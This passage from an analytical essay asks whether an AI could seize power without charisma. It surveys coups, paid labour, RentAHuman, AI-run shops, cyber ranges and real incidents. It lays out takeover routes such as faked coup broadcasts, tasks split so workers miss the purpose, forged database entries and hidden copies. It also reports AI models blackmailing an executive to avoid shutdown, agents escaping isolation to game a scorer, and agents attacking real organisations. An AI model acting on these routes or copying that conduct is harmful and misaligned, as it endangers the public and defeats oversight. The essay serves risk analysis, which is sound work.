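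The marches increased the number of precincts with very high Nazi support, but they reduced support in the areas where the party was weakest. The effects also spread to neighbourhoods the marchers never entered. Caprettini and colleagues inferred social ties between neighbourhoods from the 1918 flu, since people in places where deaths rose at the same time probably mixed with each other. Nazi support in 1932 spread along the same ties. This indirect spread accounted for up to half of the total effect and lasted at least a year.

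These results conflict less with Selb and Munzert's than they seem to. The average county in the speech study had about 41,000 voters, so a gain in one district and a backlash in the next could have cancelled out. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Hamburg the average rose too. Marches may also reach people whom speeches miss. People choose to attend a speech, and many who do are already supporters, while a march also passes the homes of people who would not have gone to one.

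Neither explanation has much to do with charisma. A long column of marchers shows that a group is large and confident, whether or not any of the marchers is likeable. An AI would still find this hard to copy, because it would need thousands of people willing to march.

Radio is closer to the case of an AI, because listeners hear a voice without meeting anyone. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), whose work Selb and Munzert summarise, estimated radio reception in each area. Before the Nazis came to power, places with better reception gave them fewer votes, because most political programmes supported the government. Soon after the Nazis took over the stations, the relationship reversed. Control of the programmes had changed in those few months, while Hitler's personality and the audience's had changed little.

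In the United States, the Catholic priest Charles Coughlin built a radio audience of many millions in the 1930s. Listeners sent him money and so many letters that he needed a staff of clerks to open them. The economist Tianyi Wang used variation in signal strength and found that exposure to Coughlin's attacks on President Franklin Roosevelt reduced Roosevelt's vote in 1936. Coughlin's influence is evidence against Fodor's doubt that anyone could inspire devotion at a distance.

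Yet Coughlin gained very little power from it. He had devoted listeners but no party machine, office or armed men. The presidential candidate he backed in 1936 won about 2% of the vote, and Roosevelt carried all but two states. In 1942 his archbishop ordered him to give up politics, and he obeyed.

### What the vote counts can't show

Election results are weak evidence of a leader's effect on their closest followers, the unpaid disciples in Weber's account of charisma. A speech might win no extra votes directly but persuade a hundred organisers to work without pay, and those organisers might then win votes in every town they visit.

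The Nazi Party partly fits this picture. It fell apart while Hitler was in prison and recovered under him after his release. In December 1932, after an election setback, Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, resigned because Hitler refused to join a government except as chancellor. Hitler appealed to the personal loyalty of the party's leaders, and hardly anyone followed Strasser out. A leader who commanded less loyalty might have lost half the party.

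Selb and Munzert note that Hitler's speeches may have served purposes besides winning votes, such as raising money, recruiting members and making the party look energetic. The statistical evidence for this is thin. They found that Hitler tended to visit places where the party organisation was weak, perhaps to build it up. But in the years after an election, the organisation grew no faster in places he had visited than elsewhere. Their membership samples were too small to show whether people joined in the weeks right after a speech.

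The most defensible argument for charisma is that unpaid workers need some other reason to stay, and devotion to a leader is a strong one. The early Nazi Party, for example, paid most of its workers nothing. An AI with no money could be in the same position, but one with money could pay people. An AI could also use copies of itself, which would not need a salary or a leader to admire.

### Coups and the fear of backing the loser

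Many people who seized power were army officers who staged coups without trying to win over the public. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* and interviewed participants in coups in Ghana. He argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers care less about who rules than about avoiding a civil war inside the army and avoiding the losing side, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do.

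Suppose a battalion commander has no preference between the president and the plotters, and would go to prison if he backed the loser. He should join the coup if he thinks it has a better than even chance. At dawn he puts the chance at 30% and stays in barracks. Then a calm voice on national radio falsely announces that the army has taken control and all units have declared their support. He now puts the chance at 60%, and knows that every other commander has heard the same broadcast and is making the same calculation. They all join, which makes the announcement true.

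Coup plotters often head for the radio station to change what officers expect of each other. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it can work even if the officers don't like or trust the speaker.

Hitler's attempted coup in 1923 fits this account well. He burst into a Munich beer hall and won over a sceptical crowd with a speech, but the army and the police did not join him. The next day the police fired on his marchers and the coup collapsed.

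A leader's presence can still matter at the critical moment, because people look for signs of who is winning. When hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, their nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, appeared at a televised press conference with trembling hands. Boris Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance, and the coup failed within three days. Yeltsin looked more like a winner, but he had also won the Russian presidency in an election two months earlier, which gave soldiers a lawful reason to listen to him, and the plotters had failed to arrest him.

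An AI would not need charisma to exploit this mechanism, but it would need to control the channels that officers trust, or at least be able to fake messages on them. It would also have to keep up the deception while commanders phoned one another to check. The plotters Singh describes were officers whom other officers knew by name, and a commander might be much slower to go along with an announcement if he found out that no general was behind it.

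### Keeping the right people paid

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) explains how rulers keep power once they have it, using what political scientists call selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support he needs. In a large democracy the winning coalition can include millions of voters, too many to buy one by one, so the leader does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and security. In a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers, and the cheapest way to keep their support is to pay them privately.

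The theory also explains why officers can stay loyal to a ruler who pays them, even if they feel no affection for him. A rival can promise them more money, but they can't be sure he will still need them once he has won. Changing sides is therefore risky if many other people could replace them.

For example, suppose a dictator takes in $100 million a year and needs 100 officers, whom he can pick from a pool of 10,000. He pays each officer $500,000, which leaves $50 million for himself. A rival offers the officers all of the first year's revenue, or $1 million each. After that year, the rival will choose his own 100 officers from the pool, so each defector has a 1% chance of keeping a place at the old salary.

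Over ten years, an officer who stays loyal earns 10 × $500,000, or $5 million. An officer who defects earns $1 million in the first year, then has a 1% chance of a place under the rival. He can expect 9 × 1% × $500,000 over the remaining years, for a total of about $1.05 million, so he stays loyal even if he dislikes the dictator. The dictator could cut salaries to about $101,000 before defecting became more profitable, but would have to pay more if officers were harder to replace. If the pool held only 200 officers, a defector would have a 50% chance of a place under the rival, and the dictator would have to pay at least about $182,000.

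This model is encouraging for an AI that already controls a state's revenue, but not for one that is still trying to take over, because that AI is in the rival's position. Its recruits would have to ask whether it would need any humans after it had won. If it had robots and copies of itself, it might not, and then its promise of a share in the new order would be worthless. The AI could get round this by paying in advance or by hiding what the work was for.

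The model leaves out fear, ideology and affection, so it can't show that these don't matter. Fodor could also point out that the model starts with a ruler who already has the treasury. Weber, who thought a staff bound only by money was relatively unstable, would probably expect some of the officers to defect even when staying was the better financial choice.

### Office and trust

Coup plotters use other officers' habit of obeying orders, and dictators pay out of the state's revenue, so both depend on institutions that existed before them. Patel (2026) makes a related argument about AI in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Someone pointed out that by this definition Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin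 would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Patel concludes that he had really been defining power. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have exceptional amounts of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. AI companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that this kind of ability has much to do with power.

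Hitler's career supports the emphasis on holding office. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and in November 1932 they lost votes. Caprettini and colleagues recount that by December many observers thought the Nazis would never govern. In late January 1933, conservative advisers persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. Hitler's personal appeal had not won over Hindenburg, who had long disliked him and whose signature he needed. Once in office, the Nazis used the police to suppress their opponents, and by the summer they had banned every other party.

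But charisma can also help someone gain the office that gives them power. The conservatives thought Hitler was worth appointing because he led the largest party in parliament, and he led it partly because of his hold over its members. Trump's authority comes from his office, which he reached by winning elections, and personal appeal surely helped him win. How much charm someone needs to get an office depends on who chooses the officeholder. A presidential candidate has to appeal to millions of strangers, while Stalin only had to convince a small group of colleagues that he was a reliable administrator.

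No country's law lets an AI hold office, which is a plainer disadvantage than a lack of charm. It can't be elected, commissioned as an officer or sworn in as a judge, however appealing people find it. If authority is what matters, an AI would have to find a human who could sign the orders, whether or not it had Napoleon's magnetism. Charisma might help it win over that human, but so might a long record of good advice, which Patel's coding systems could plausibly acquire.

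Trust is also easier to lose than office. People obey a president they have stopped trusting, at least until the next election, because the law requires it. An adviser without an office could lose its influence as soon as the person it advises stops listening.

Patel doesn't conclude from his argument that AI is harmless. He allows that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He also says talents that bring an individual little power can make a group powerful. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting humanity.

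A reader who replied to the essay thought this comparison should worry Patel more than it does. People have different abilities and aims, so a human group needs someone who can hold it together, and that person ends up with the power. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI might cooperate without such a leader. If so, much of what charisma does for a human movement would be unnecessary among the AIs. This assumes that the copies would share goals and trust one another, which the reader did not argue for. Even if they did, they would start without control of a police force, a treasury or a seat in any cabinet.

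## Could money, hired workers and threats take the place of personal influence?

An AI that started without a police force or a treasury would need some other way to get people to work for it, and the obvious substitutes for personal influence are money and threats. To use money, the AI would have to get funds, pay people to do what it can't do itself, and divide the work so that no worker sees the overall purpose. Each step takes some skill in dealing with people, but seldom the charisma needed to draw a large crowd.

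### Anonymous money

The standard example of anonymous wealth is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. Nakamoto described the currency on a cryptography mailing list in 2008, discussed it with other programmers by email and on forums, and stopped communicating in 2011. By common estimates, Nakamoto holds about a million bitcoins, worth many billions of dollars. AISafety.info points out that Nakamoto didn't need to be human at any stage. That seems right, because as far as anyone knows, the other programmers never met Nakamoto or asked for proof of identity.

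Nakamoto's example doesn't show that an anonymous owner can spend such a fortune. Almost none of the coins have moved, so nobody knows whether Nakamoto could have hired a thousand people and stayed hidden. Every bitcoin transfer appears on a public ledger, and many people watch Nakamoto's addresses. The coins are also valuable only because millions of other people came to want them. To start that demand, Nakamoto had to persuade sceptical programmers by answering their technical objections, though this took no personal charm. One success is also weak evidence about the odds, because thousands of people have launched digital currencies since, and most of those currencies are worth next to nothing.

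An AI could also try trading, selling software or running a shop, or it could steal money by hacking. Trading takes hardly any social skill, but a shop's suppliers and customers must find the AI at least tolerable to deal with. Legal status is a bigger obstacle, because banks, brokers and landlords want a customer the law recognises. Nakamoto could avoid banks because Bitcoin doesn't require a bank account. An AI that needed one would probably need a human proxy to open it, so finding that first cooperative person could matter more than finding a thousand others later.

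An AI might act through a company instead. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in JURIST, describes a thought experiment that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. A company gradually replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. But humans still have to found the company, and some countries require a human to remain in it. Britain, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. That director could be a figurehead who signs what the software drafts, but he would still be a human proxy.

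### What the money would buy

Suppose an AI employs 1,000 people for a year, each working 2,000 hours at $30 an hour. Each person earns $60,000, so the total wage bill is $60 million.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit that February at about $1.5 billion. That would pay the same 1,000 people for 25 years, or 25,000 people for one year, which is a lot of labour for a single theft. But New York City has more than 30,000 police officers, and at these wages the money wouldn't pay for a force of that size for a year.

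The sum also leaves out most of an employer's costs. Thieves lose part of the money to frozen accounts and to the people who launder the rest. Workers need equipment, premises and supervisors, and some take an advance and vanish. People want higher pay for work that might send them to prison, and $30 an hour is too little to hire a virologist. The table adds some of these costs one at a time.

| Assumption (invented numbers) | Worker-years from $1.5 billion |
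|---|---|
| All the money is spendable and goes on wages | 25,000 |
| Half of it is lost to freezes and launderers | 12,500 |
| Overheads also add 50% to the cost of each worker | about 8,300 |
| Wages also double because the work is risky | about 4,200 |

Even the last figure is far more than the early steps of a takeover would need, though far less than it would take to hold down a country. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need people to rent a building and keep the servers running, which might take a few dozen.

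Fodor objected that governments can freeze an AI's money, and the Bybit case partly supports him. The FBI published addresses linked to the thieves and asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions from them. But the thieves had already spread the assets across thousands of addresses, and in April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 4% of the funds were frozen and more than a quarter could no longer be traced. The rest could still be traced, which makes stolen money harder to spend. The thieves were also an experienced, state-backed team, and an AI would have to find launderers who wouldn't keep the money for themselves.

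Freezing accounts works less well against money that an AI has earned lawfully, because the authorities need a reason to act. A software firm that pays its taxes gives them no reason until someone suspects that an AI runs it. The objection is strongest against an AI that steals its money or that people already know is hostile. An AI that was hiding its aims would try to finish hiring before people found out.

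### Working for an employer nobody has seen

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents find, hire and pay people for errands. By March, more than 590,000 people had signed up, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). By July, the platform's own count was more than 776,000, JURIST reported.

Work was much scarcer. In March the site claimed 11,300 open tasks, about one for every fifty workers, and a co-founder, Patricia Tani, told journalists that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job had gone to a different person, fewer than one worker in a hundred would have had one. The March task count probably measures places for workers rather than separate listings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303, which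 offered 12,049 places between them because a single listing might ask for 500 people to follow a social media account. The homepage gave that same number as its total of tasks.

Later counts look no better. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 980 listings on RentAHuman on 31 May and one on a rival site, Human Pages. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. A third site, GoHireHumans, had no jobs then and four by August.

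Most of the employers were not clearly artificial either. About two-thirds of the 303 listings in February came through the ordinary web page, where people type them in by hand. The other 99 came through channels built for software, which humans can also use. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare counted as real tasks, the site labelled 676 as coming from humans and 71 as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable. In February the site marked 300 of the 303 listings as human, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers have no reliable way to tell whether their employer is a person or a program.

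That finding matters more for takeover than the number of completed jobs. Hundreds of thousands of people registered on a site that advertises AI employers, so working for one evidently doesn't put everyone off, and many applied for jobs without knowing who was behind them. Some of the jobs were dubious. A February listing that asked people to open email and phone accounts in bulk drew 87 applications. Another employer wanted someone to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews, and a related advertisement from the same source drew 72. Applying is easier than doing the job, so these numbers reflect curiosity and need for money as well as willingness to break rules.

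Identity checks on the site fall mostly on workers. In YeckehZaare's main sample, nearly 31% of listings asked workers to prove who they were, and 37% asked for photographs. The payment system checks payers to some extent, because it runs on ordinary cards and bank transfers. The site also refused tasks to the lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary because he was registering from Iran. An AI using a proxy's valid card could therefore pass such checks, even though they can exclude an honest worker for his nationality alone.

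Working through the site could also be miserable. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, asked for $5 an hour and no bots contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself. One employer, offering $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, never replied. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and when Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. For the third job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a taxi to a meeting point that changed on the way, then learned that the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and all three jobs were advertising for AI start-ups.

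Rogers didn't do the work Adi offered to pay him for, partly because it sent so many messages that it put him off. An employer doesn't need to be loved, but it does need to avoid pestering the people it wants to hire. A human may have been partly to blame, since Becher reports that founders of AI start-ups were micromanaging some of the supposedly autonomous bots.

### When the manager is a machine

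RentAHuman shows what happens when an agent hires strangers for an hour. The company Andon Labs has tested something closer to ordinary employment, first with Anthropic and then on its own.

In Project Vend, announced by Anthropic in June 2025, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second AI, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's boss. After these changes, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money. Anthropic partly credits procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Seymour Cash helped less, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often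 as it refused them.

Most of the remaining failures came from dealing badly with people. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed him and ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

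Claudius couldn't tell when someone was lying to it, and more charisma would not have reduced its losses on tungsten. Detecting lies may be the most important social skill for an AI that relies on payment, because anyone who offers money to strangers attracts people who want the money without doing the work. Anthropic also didn't let Claudius make payments itself, so a human checked every purchase.

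Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, more freedom. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna with a budget of $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and advertised for staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It didn't always mention that it was an AI unless an applicant asked, and it explained that saying so in the advertisement might deter good candidates. Euronews (2026) reported that another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm and hired its baristas in much the same way.

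An AI can already recruit staff for an ordinary job without charm, by offering a wage and making a phone call. Managing them was harder. One worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy, and humans then dismissed the worker. Another worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

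Weber would have recognised the problem at the shop, where workers had little reason to exert themselves because months of warnings had led to nothing. Nobody hated Luna or rebelled. A human boss with no charm would probably have dismissed the latecomer much sooner, as Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted. Luna needed a reminder of its own rules, but better models may not have this weakness of memory.

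The experiment also depended heavily on humans. Andon Labs signed the lease, and Moneywise reports that it still approves significant purchases. It formally employs the staff, so they knew a real company was responsible for their wages. Neither business was doing well. By August the shop had made no profit. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but AP (2026) reported in May that it had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget.

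Luna's staff supply the friendly face that the AI lacks. They greet customers and make the shop feel human, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). An AI can hire people to do this when it is selling candles, but hiring someone to be the face of a political movement would bring back Fodor's worry about depending on a front man.

### Work whose purpose nobody sees

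A worker who knows he is helping a machine take over the world has strong reasons to refuse or go to the police. The third step in the money route is meant to keep him from finding out. A lawyer writing in JURIST argues that an agent can split a harmful project into small, innocent-looking errands and give each to a different person, so that only the agent sees how they fit together. Employers have long divided labour, but the lawyer argues that software can do it faster and among more strangers.

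Hiring people without telling them what their work is for has succeeded on a huge scale before. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, many of them enriching uranium, and most did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb until one destroyed Hiroshima. But the project had advantages that an AI would lack. The workers knew that their own government was employing them in a war that most of them supported, so they had good reason not to ask questions. Guards and censors dealt with those who asked anyway. An AI would have to supply a believable cover story, which takes some skill at deception, or choose jobs so ordinary that nobody wants an explanation.

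Some invented numbers illustrate why secrecy matters so much. Suppose 1,000 workers know the purpose and each has a 0.5% chance of informing the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, so exposure is almost certain. If instead nobody knows the purpose, and each worker has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing something odd and exposing the plan by reporting it, the chance of exposure falls to about 1%. In reality these chances aren't independent, because one arrest can lead investigators to everyone who received money from the same account.

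Splitting a job to hide its purpose also makes it harder to do well. Somebody has to specify each piece, check it and fit it to the others, and an engineer who doesn't know what a part is for can't notice when his instructions for it are wrong. Some jobs can't be split at all. A person asked to attack a power station, for example, will understand what he is being asked to do.

People have accepted even that kind of work from strangers online. European officials say Russian intelligence services have recruited saboteurs through messaging apps since the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2025 a British court jailed Dylan Earl for 17 years for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Prosecutors said contacts linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner had recruited him over Telegram, and he found other men to start the fire for money. In Lithuania, prosecutors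 said a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in 2024 after his handlers promised him €10,000 and a car.

These cases are the best evidence that an AI could pay people to commit serious crimes without charming them, because the recruits knew little about their paymasters and had no reason to admire them. But Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2024 that using criminals and other proxies had made Russia's operations less professional. Both plots ended in arrests, and investigators worked out which country was behind them. The handlers mostly stayed out of reach, so a patient employer could replace the arrested men. The public record is also skewed, because the police know far more about the saboteurs they caught than about any they missed.

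### Threats

An AI with leverage over someone can use threats instead of payment. In 2025 Anthropic ran simulations to test whether language models would do this. In the best-known simulation, a model managing email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80%.

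The scenario didn't require charm, because the executive had a reason to comply whether or not he liked the software. But no real person was threatened, so the tests measured whether the models were willing to blackmail someone, not whether it would work. The scenario also left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and its artificiality affected the results. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested.

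Newer models behave better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in these tests, and *Teaching Claude why*, published later, describes how Anthropic reduced such behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 was also better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, misbehaviour rose in some of the tests, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real situations. These results concern whether a model would choose to make threats, and a misaligned AI that did choose to could presumably still write a blackmail email.

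Blackmail is a poor basis for a large organisation. Each victim has a reason to expose the blackmailer, and once the secret is out, the leverage is gone. It suits cases where one official has to do one thing once, such as suppressing an alarming report.

Combining threats with money works better. The Colombian drug trafficker Pablo Escobar offered judges and police officers "silver or lead", meaning a bribe or a bullet. He and his allies used bombs and bribes to fight the extradition of Colombians to the United States, and the 1991 constitution banned it. Yet he never controlled the state, and the police shot him dead in 1993. He also paid for housing and football pitches in the poor districts of Medellín and was popular there, so he didn't rely on threats and money alone.

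### What wages don't buy

Most paid work needs only that the worker turn up and do roughly what the contract says. A takeover might also need people to risk their lives, keep silent under interrogation, or carry on after the pay stops. Machiavelli warned rulers that mercenaries were happy to serve in peacetime but ran away when war came, because a small wage isn't enough to make a man willing to die.

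Devotion to a leader is only one source of that willingness. The American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz studied German prisoners of the Second World War to find out why their army had kept fighting when it was plainly losing. They concluded in 1948 that most soldiers had fought on mainly out of loyalty to the small group of comrades they lived with, and that units fell apart when those groups did. Political conviction mattered to a hard core. Hitler's appeal also played a part, since many prisoners still trusted him, but it explained less than loyalty to comrades did.

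An employer without charm could in principle benefit from loyalty between comrades. The French Foreign Legion takes in foreigners who often have no attachment to France and turns them into reliable soldiers through years of living and training together. But this loyalty depends on people knowing one another and sharing a task. An AI that hid its purpose by hiring people separately for errands would keep them strangers, so they would not develop that commitment. If it built a close-knit force instead, it would have to give hundreds of people who talk to each other every evening a reason for what they are doing.

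## Could an AI act through computer systems without persuading anyone?

An AI would not need to persuade people who already follow instructions without asking who wrote them. For example, when a police officer checks a driver's identity and the database shows an arrest warrant, the officer arrests the driver. An AI that could add entries to that database could have people jailed without hiring, threatening or persuading any officers.

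Weber's account of legal authority explains why this works. The officer obeys the warrant because he assumes a court issued it, though he has probably never met the judge. People obey a forged entry as they would a real one until somebody checks it. Machines don't check unless an engineer has built in a check. A valve in a water plant opens when its controller receives the right signal, whoever sent it. In the terms of the parcel example, forging the warrant is deception, while opening the valve bypasses people.

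Britain's Horizon scandal shows how long people can trust a false record. From 1999, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Over about sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, many of them on the strength of those figures, and some went to prison insisting that the software was wrong. Nobody had hacked the system, and the investigators and judges were relying on its false figures while doing their ordinary jobs.

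Trust in a system can also be brief. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Many residents took shelter, and 38 minutes passed before officials sent a correction to the same phones. Sometimes people don't obey a system at all. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction.

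Petrov doubted an extraordinary computer warning, while the Post Office's investigators believed computer records that seemed to show one more dishonest shopkeeper. An AI that issued false instructions would therefore probably do best with routine ones. Such instructions seldom decide who governs a country, although enough frozen bank accounts, cancelled passes and misdirected deliveries might cripple a ministry before anyone noticed the pattern.

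An AI that acts through machines gives people fewer chances to doubt it than one that has to persuade them. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice about global problems, lists hacking first among seven techniques a power-seeking AI might use. One of its examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant with no internet connection. The worm also sent normal readings to the control room, so engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens.

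One takeover story describes something like Stuxnet on the scale of a whole economy. An AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't really understand, and keeps it secret to protect its lead. The adviser breaks into rival companies and plants copies of itself, while each company's staff think they are using their own product. The copies supply every company with advances, one company lets the AI build helpful robots, and rival countries automate their factories and armies to keep up. By the end, people can follow events only through monitoring systems that the AI controls.

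The AI persuades someone once in this story, when it gets permission to build the robots, and the company has commercial reasons to agree. Keeping copies hidden inside several rival companies for years is harder. Real AI agents have so far been much better at breaking into computer systems than the story requires, but nobody has shown that they can stay hidden for that long.

### What AI agents have broken into

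The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and taking full control of it requires 32 steps. The agent starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

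In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same. CyberScoop reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of the ranges AISI was then using. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, and it succeeded 73% of the time.

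These ranges left out two of the hardest parts of a real attack. AISI explains that the attacker started with access to the network and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Human attackers often deceive someone to get that initial access, so the ranges could not show whether an AI would have to.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted attack path (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

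AISI calls these December results "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, was more cautious. He said they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, though he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. The tests are therefore strong evidence that these models can get past technical defences, but they provide very little evidence about whether the models could get past people who are watching.

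Agents have also broken into real organisations without being asked to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. They got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords and did not have to trick any employees.

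In one of the three cases, Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software registry to publish a malicious package. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number that the model tried and failed to buy. It then found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. An AI's lack of legal identity, which makes it hard to open a bank account, was only a minor obstacle here. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the software within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installed such packages automatically, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

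The largest known case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been isolated found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages on an internal system. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

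For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that those with impossible tasks could get a passing mark. OpenAI found that its actual scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to beat, so the effort gained them nothing.

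None of these agents was trying to take over anything, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The incidents are better evidence of ability than of intent. They show that agents can get into real companies' computer systems, sometimes by accident, without charming or paying anyone.

### Where people still come in

Human hackers often rely on social engineering, deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access to a system or taking a harmful action. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that 16% of breaches began with phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a file. Another 22% began with stolen or guessed credentials, and 20% with software flaws. These figures exclude cases where staff made a mistake or abused their own access.

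The 16% figure understates deception, because attackers had probably phished some of the stolen passwords earlier. Verizon's broader figure, that about 60% of breaches involved a human element, overstates it because it also counts plain errors. A fair guess seems to be that between a sixth and a half of ordinary intrusions involve deception. Even at the high end, many would begin without fooling anyone. A human attacker who sends a phishing email has usually picked the easiest way in, and there may be others.

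Verizon's data for that edition stopped in October 2024, before hacking agents were common. Since at least August 2026, criminals have used an open-source tool called ARTEX, which directs AI agents to break into networks once a person has set the goal. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that some of these intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC's finding that none of the weaknesses in recent agent-driven attacks were new, but that attackers could exploit them more quickly, persistently and cheaply. If agents can try every neglected web portal at very little cost, deceiving employees may become less important, though nobody has published figures showing this.

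An agent may still turn to people when the technical route is blocked. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026, with internet access allowed and the developers' filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

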